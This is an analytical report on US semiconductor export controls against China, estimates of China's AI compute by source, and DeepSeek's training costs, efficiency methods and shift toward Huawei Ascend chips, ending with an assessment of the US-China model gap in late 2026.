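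Sales picked up after the first import licences. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. Jensen Huang, who has long argued for selling to China, returned as chief executive later that month.

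### Smuggling and data centres abroad

Chinese companies can also obtain American chips by smuggling them or by renting them in another country. In a second report, the House Select Committee described both legal and illegal routes and alleged that China relied on smuggling networks and "industrial-scale fraud" (ChinaTechNews, *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial*, November 2026).

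Estimates of how much restricted compute China obtained vary. Reuters found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects that used restricted Nvidia chips, according to 吳 (2026) in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*. A commentary that ChinaTechNews republished as *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) put the value of restricted chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. It also reported that Huang told Congress in testimony that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

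Renting advanced chips was mostly legal for Chinese companies until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect and restricted much of it. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The requirement applies worldwide. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after buying the chips. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts.

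Law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) put the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, far below the tens of thousands in a leading training system. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot stay under the limit by splitting its chips between connected sites.

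The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company and the supplier meets reporting requirements. And it makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign factories, which could help prevent a repeat of Huawei's purchases from TSMC through intermediaries.

Its effect will take time to appear. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, so some of this business may continue. Enforcement has also been slow. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026. Officials had been pressing for this for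 months.

### How much compute China has

There is no reliable count of China's compute by source, but the available figures indicate the rough scale. The table uses assumed prices of $30,000 for an H200, $30,000 to $40,000 for a smuggled chip, and $40,000 for the newer chips in rented data centres, which is the price Epoch AI used for a B300. The row on rented capacity is based on a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre sales in 2027. The amounts cover different periods, so they cannot be added together.

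| Source | Evidence | Approximate size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output in 2026 | Computing power of 880,000 H100s | Leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese designers |
| Licensed imports | Nvidia's sales in one quarter of 2026 | 80,000 H200s | Sales were much lower earlier in the year and then stopped |
| Smuggled chips | $3 billion to $10 billion of hardware | 75,000 to 330,000 chips | Project costs include more than chips, and the larger figure is an allegation |
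| Rented capacity abroad | Jefferies' forecast of lost Nvidia sales | Up to 1.1 to 1.6 million chips a year | Many of these chips would have served other customers |

Rented capacity could be as large a source of compute as Huawei. If only a fifth of the sales in Jefferies' forecast would have served Chinese companies, that would be about 220,000 to 310,000 chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the average Nvidia chip made in 2026 has the computing power of about four H100s, so these chips would be equivalent to roughly 0.9 to 1.2 million H100s.

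Rhodium Group compared the total compute available to Chinese firms with all the compute installed in the United States. It estimated that cancelling H200 licences and strictly enforcing controls on smuggling and remote access would increase the US lead in 2027 from six times to twelve times. If the US total is the same in both cases, licensed H200s, smuggling and remote access supply about half of the compute available to Chinese firms. In another Rhodium scenario, which allows China some access, the US lead in 2027 is seven times, and by the same calculation the foreign share is about two fifths.

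An earlier estimate gave a similar ratio. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that about 75 percent of the computing power in its database of large AI clusters was in the United States and 15 percent was in China, a ratio of five to one. But the database covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and it sorted clusters by location, so capacity that Chinese companies rented abroad did not count as Chinese. The two ratios, five and six, are too close, and the methods too different, to show that the US lead grew.

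Rhodium's forecasts for 2030 vary much more:

| US policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow Chinese firms to rent from American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The range from 3 to 17 spans different scenarios and is not a statistical margin of error. It shows how much depends on SMIC and CXMT. The United States stays ahead in every scenario.

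### Do the controls work?

Supporters of tighter controls argue that compute is the United States' main advantage and that it may matter most in the next few years. Rhodium Group names the AI developer Anthropic among those who hold this view. These supporters expect AI systems to take over much of the work of building their successors, which could give the leading country a lasting advantage. They therefore consider even a delay of a year or two valuable, and leaks more important than lost sales.

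Huang and other opponents expect AI to progress more gradually. They argue that controls push Chinese customers towards Huawei, whose added revenue funds its next generation of chips, and that the United States loses a source of influence. In their view, China would remain dependent on Nvidia's hardware and software if it built its AI on them.

When Washington offered China better chips, the H20 and H200, Beijing restricted them. Chinese policy had also favoured self-reliance long before 2022. Both facts weaken the opponents' case for loosening export controls. But opponents can answer that the earlier controls had convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, and that lifting some of them later could not restore its trust.

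The cost to American companies is also disputed. Jefferies' forecast suggests a large loss, but Kress said demand for newer chips would protect Nvidia's overall revenue. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other buyers the chips it does not sell to China, but the cost would grow if supply caught up with demand.

Rhodium's scenarios suggest that each side's case depends on how strict controls affect Chinese production. If they have little effect, strict enforcement raises the American lead in 2030 from 5 times to 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly, or from 3 times to 5 times if it grows fast. But if strict controls turn slow growth into fast growth, the 2030 lead is 5 times under either policy, though strict controls would still have given the United States a larger lead in 2027.

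The best evidence would be a comparison of Chinese production with and without controls. If Chinese toolmakers gained market share much faster in restricted chipmaking tools than in similar unrestricted ones, controls probably sped up substitution. After February 2027, output from SMIC and CXMT well above the forecasts SemiAnalysis published before the new cloud rule would support the opponents. If Chinese firms' total compute instead falls and domestic chips do not make up the loss for several years, the supporters have the better case.

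### The Commission's later reports

In its November 2025 report, the Commission recommended that Congress put export controls and sanctions under a single body because China was systematically evading them. The proposal was more ambitious than the task force the Commission had requested a year earlier, and it emphasized enforcement.

The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's effort to control every layer of AI, from silicon wafers to finished models. The Commission found that China still trailed in advanced chipmaking, memory, tools and software. It called the gap in compute "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*. In 2024 it had predicted only that controls would help preserve the lead.

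吳 reported that procurement records from 2019 to 2025 showed units linked to the Chinese military seeking Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for work that included cybersecurity and nuclear simulation. The records are good evidence that these buyers preferred Nvidia's chips, but weaker evidence of how much compute the military lacked. The Commission had suggested in 2024 that national security uses might need relatively little compute.

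The Commission's explanation for the gap is probably right about the most powerful chips. Washington never approved Nvidia's Blackwell generation for China, and Chinese companies smuggled restricted chips or rented them abroad. The explanation is weaker for the H200, because Beijing chose to limit it. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counted 30 recommendations in the new report, ten of which the Commission treated as priorities.

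### Why the changing rules make the 2024 judgment hard to score

The Commission made its forecasts before the country-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) existed, and it expected faulty dies to be the main problem. By 2026, memory was limiting Ascend production more than SMIC's factories were, so part of the shortage the Commission predicted came from a rule it had not taken into account.

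The forecast about compute is similarly hard to assess because the controls changed. Washington tightened them on memory, relaxed them for the H20 and H200, and left cloud access open until November 2026. The US kept its lead throughout, which could mean that the controls were effective even with gaps, or that American companies were building data centres so quickly that the controls mattered less. If the lead widens after February 2027, that will be partly due to a rule that BIS issued two years after the forecast to close a gap the Commission had pointed out.

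## DeepSeek's models and what they show about limited compute

In 2024 the Commission judged China's AI models as well as its chips. It wrote that most experts thought the United States led in generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code (p. 194). Industry insiders told the *New York Times* in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April that they were at least two years behind (p. 195).

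The Commission also thought censorship might hold Chinese models back. Developers had to test their models for "safe" answers on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. But the Commission noted that some analysts already put models from Baidu and Zhipu close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures.

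Two months after the Commission reported, a little-known company called DeepSeek made the US lead look much smaller. DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, before the first country-wide export controls. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

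### What V3 and R1 cost to train

Developers use compute in two stages. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Inference, or serving, is running the finished model for users. The figures that made DeepSeek famous cover only part of training and none of inference.

These figures come from DeepSeek's own papers, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, and a token is a word or part of a word.

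| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | New model, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens | V3's base model, with extra training in reasoning |
| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | 512 Nvidia H800s |
| GPU hours | 2.788 million | 147,000 |
| Stated cost | $5.576 million | $294,000 |

DeepSeek calculated both costs by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and DeepSeek ran experiments on A100s to prepare for R1. CSIS reported an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That spending is nearly 300 times the stated cost of V3, although the servers also supported many other projects.

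Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had invented its results or secretly used banned H100s. University researchers in the United States reproduced some of the results. V3's design suits the H800's slower links, because much of the engineering reduces or hides the time chips spend exchanging data. This is good evidence that DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s alone, but it does not rule out that the company owned H100s.

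### How V3 saved compute

V3 saves the most compute by using only a small part of the model for each token. Much of each layer consists of many small networks called experts. For each token, V3 scores the experts and uses the eight best matches, along with shared experts that process every token. Only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, about 5.5 percent, are active for any one token, which reduces the arithmetic roughly in proportion.

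But all 671 billion parameters still have to be held in memory, spread across many chips that pass tokens to one another. On the H800s, this communication took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to four servers and scheduled the transfers to run during other calculations. It also adjusted the scores to steer tokens away from overloaded experts, so that chips would not sit idle while others finished.

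V3 also compresses the memory it uses for attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier text. A standard model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token and retrieves them each time it generates a new token. V3 stores a much shorter summary and reconstructs the keys and values from it. This helps mainly with inference, where long conversations can otherwise fill a chip's memory.

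Finally, DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits can represent few distinct values, so one very large number can force the others in its group to round to nearly zero. To limit this rounding error, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups and added up the results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

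### DeepSeek and the export controls

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, American chips made in Taiwan that the 2022 rule let Nvidia sell to China for a year before BIS closed the loophole. Many commentators in both countries concluded that DeepSeek had proved the export controls a failure, and CSIS found some merit in this because of the loophole. V3 is evidence about that loophole, but it cannot show how well the controls worked after BIS closed it. It is also not evidence that China is self-sufficient in chips, since DeepSeek relied on American ones.

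V3 shows that a shortage of compute reduces model quality less than many people assumed. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, far fewer chips than in the American systems that Triolo and Schaefer described, to produce a model that matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of standard tests. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, but only 30 percent on a test of factual knowledge, against 47 percent for o1. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, which implies a lag of about half a year, compared with the one or two years in the Commission's report.

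The usual reply is that efficiency gains also help companies with more compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a company with ten times its rival's compute keeps that tenfold advantage. DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies soon began adapting them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that developers put such savings into "training smarter models" rather than cutting their budgets.

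This is a good argument about who will have the best model, but it is weaker for uses where a model only has to be good enough, because efficiency lets companies with little compute serve those uses.

DeepSeek has never treated efficiency as a substitute for chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2023 that his team had always aimed to use as much computing power as possible. Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

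### From Nvidia to Ascend

DeepSeek's next major model, V4, has 1.6 trillion parameters in its larger version, of which 49 billion are active for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when processing a million tokens of text, it needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as the earlier V3.2 and 10 percent as much attention memory. The memory saving is especially useful in China, where the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits production of Ascend chips.

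DeepSeek probably trained V4 on Nvidia chips. It built on V3's training software and wrote a replacement for Nvidia's standard mathematics library, which it would not have needed on other hardware. But it was already preparing for Huawei's Ascend chips. It used both Nvidia and Ascend chips to test a V4 technique that overlaps communication with calculation, and reported that the technique made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast.

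Ascend chips have proved more useful for inference than for training. A small group of chips can answer a query, while training a large model requires thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks, so one slow part delays the rest. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training.

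An experiment at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute shows some of the difficulties. The institute trained the finished V4 further on Ascend 910Cs to solve planning problems such as scheduling. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that the chips at first ran at only 11.67 percent of their rated speed and spent 52 percent of their running time on communication. V4's attention method saves arithmetic by selecting only some of the earlier text, but this left the chips' arithmetic units mostly idle while the hardware fetched scattered data. After rewriting much of the software, the team reached 34.22 percent of the rated speed, almost three times the original figure.

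This was probably the project that James (2026) described in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The Shenzhen government said the team had used 1,000 chips. The work shows that Ascend chips can update every parameter of a very large model, but it was far smaller than the original training on 33 trillion tokens, so it does not show that the chips could train such a model from scratch.

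DeepSeek's own support for Huawei grew in the autumn. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries. By December it was serving a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, to customers on Ascend 950s, and TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) described the traffic as substantial. Over two hours, the system typically began answering in 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens a second for each user. Prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of that text, so the chips did much less work than prompts of that length would normally require. The same code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

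DeepSeek may next train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributed the plan to a Chinese newspaper's industry sources, and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) gave the date. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

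There is little sign so far that China's best models were trained on Chinese chips. In September the news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) that the developers of the country's largest models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had never advertised training them on domestic hardware. A company that had done so would have had good reason to say so.

### The gap in late 2026

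On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long such models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind proprietary models, while Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

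A short delay can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 on its release, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of leading models from OpenAI and Google (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December, Kimi trailed the top proprietary models by 11 to 12 points on the firm's Intelligence Index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). If both comparisons used the same scale, the best American score had risen by eight or nine points in six weeks.

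Other estimates from 2026 point to a lag of months rather than years. DeepSeek put V4 about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. Bloomberg Intelligence found a performance gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Ahmed warned in November that the lag could reach nine months, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

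The United States therefore still led, as the Commission's experts had believed, but by less than they had estimated in 2024. These comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies have not released. They are also a poor measure of the effects of censorship, because tests of mathematics and coding rarely involve politics.

### How much of the gap comes from compute

A rough calculation suggests that compute could account for the whole gap. CSIS cited estimates by Epoch AI that the computing resources behind leading models were growing 4.6-fold a year, while better methods made each unit of compute three times as effective each year. Together, these increase the leaders' effective compute 13.8-fold a year. Epoch AI and Rhodium Group estimated that the United States had roughly five or six times as much compute as China. At that rate of growth, China would be seven or eight months behind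 if its methods were equally good.

Kimi's lag of about three months is well below that, which suggests that something is partly making up for the shortage of compute. But the calculation uses growth rates from early 2025, and the ratio covers all computing in each country, including the large share used to serve users, so it doesn't show how much compute any one developer had for training.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, may help make up for the shortage. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguished the abilities that Chinese developers build with their own compute, talent and data from those they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other routes. They argued that distillation deserves particular attention because its influence may be large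 and American companies could do more to prevent it. If those companies succeeded, Chinese models could fall further behind even if China had as many chips as before.
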